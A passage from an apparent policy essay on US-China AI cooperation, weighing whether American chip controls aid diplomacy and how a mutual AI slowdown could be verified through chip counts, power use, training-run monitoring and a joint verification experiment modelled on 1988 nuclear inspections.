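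Bessent's claim, though, is about the lead itself, and some evidence supports it. Mythos Preview, which alarmed Beijing, appeared shortly before the May summit, and a government that fears a rival's model has reason to want a hotline and to learn how the rival tests its systems. But Mythos Preview also spurred Chinese companies to compete, and the September agreement went further than the May discussions even though Kimi K3 had narrowed the gap in the meantime.

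Other explanations are at least as plausible. Washington proposed the incident channel. Both presidents wanted to keep the trade truce, and AI was one item in a broader effort to stabilise relations. Bessent also has a reason to credit the lead, since he uses it to defend American policy.

The November rule is better evidence that controls don't make cooperation impossible. Beijing condemned the rule but went ahead with the summit, where the leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for what Xinhua calls "strategic stability". The rule may still have done harm. Xi may have wanted the meeting for reasons unrelated to AI, and China can still retaliate when the minerals truce expires in January.

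All these agreements required little of either government. A hotline does not reduce the American lead or require China to give up a chance of catching up, so both governments can want one while racing at full speed. Neither has yet revealed what it would accept in a slowdown. Pressure may have helped start a conversation, but there is no sign that it has made China more willing to slow down.

### What each side would have to see

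Unlike hotlines, a slowdown would need a great deal of inspection, because in the table China gets 39 points by racing secretly and only 27 by keeping the deal. If the United States catches it and both return to racing under current controls, China gets 18. Cheating would therefore leave China worse off on average only if the chance of detection were above 57 per cent. A threat to respond with much tighter controls would lower that threshold to 40 per cent. With different point values, the United States would also be tempted to cheat.

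Inspectors could look for several kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What it would show | How a cheat might hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | How much compute a country has | Keep smuggled or home-made chips off the books |
| Power use | The size and activity of large data centres | Spread chips over many ordinary-looking sites |
| Training runs | Whether a developer is building a much stronger model | Disguise the run as other work |
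| Records of AI use in research | How far AI is speeding up its own development | Keep a second set of private systems |

Verification usually starts with compute, and Brundage and Werner expect the two countries to check commitments by tracking it. Chips can be counted and use a lot of electricity. An H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts including cooling and networking, so the 452,000 H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates smugglers brought into China would need about 630 megawatts. A single site of that size would be hard to hide, but twenty sites of about 32 megawatts each could pass for ordinary data centres. These smaller sites would be poor for training one huge model but quite good for running thousands of AI systems that do research.

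The limits Amodei proposes, such as the 60- to 90-day wait, would be hard to verify. Satellite images and chip counts can't show whether a company is waiting, so inspectors would need access to its records and staff, as the embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI have. Beijing would have little reason to trust evaluators chosen by American companies, and letting Chinese inspectors into those companies would make model weights easier to steal. China would probably object just as strongly to American inspectors at Alibaba or DeepSeek.

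Chip controls can help governments count chips. Licences and the tests of H200 shipments create records of who bought what, and the Chip Security Act would add tracking after sale. If legal sales were part of a deal, both governments would know about those chips from the start.

A ban has the opposite effect on chips that get through anyway. A company that smuggled chips has to hide them, and declaring them under a treaty would expose it and its suppliers to punishment. Negotiators might need to offer an amnesty to get an honest count. ChinaTalk's highest estimate of smuggled chips is already nearly seven times its lowest. Rhodium Group thinks the United States must close the routes for smuggling and unregulated rental before it can have any coherent policy, strict or lenient.

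Compute is easier to monitor when it is rented. In one of Rhodium's scenarios, Chinese developers rent American compute only through large American cloud companies. That would help the United States enforce an agreement, but China would learn nothing about American developers and would depend on a rival's goodwill. If the November rule pushes Chinese companies towards Huawei's chips instead, the United States will have to estimate their compute from factories and memory supplies, as Epoch AI does now.

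*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from July 2026, urged the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Nearly 1,400 employees of frontier companies had signed it by mid-September, according to Leicht and Singer. Singer considers such tools essential because the companies and governments do not trust each other, but he calls the science of verification "nascent" and says it is not yet clear what is technically possible.

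Brundage and Werner suggest the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 as a model. American and Soviet scientists visited each other's nuclear test sites and measured an explosion at each to compare their methods of estimating its size. Two years later, the countries ratified a 1974 treaty that limited underground tests. For AI, the United States and China could each run a training job of known size and see whether the other's instruments measured it correctly. This would test the tools before either government had to rely on them, and neither would have to slow down first. Finding a hidden training run would still be harder than finding a hidden nuclear test, because a training run doesn't produce the seismic waves that let other countries detect a large underground explosion.
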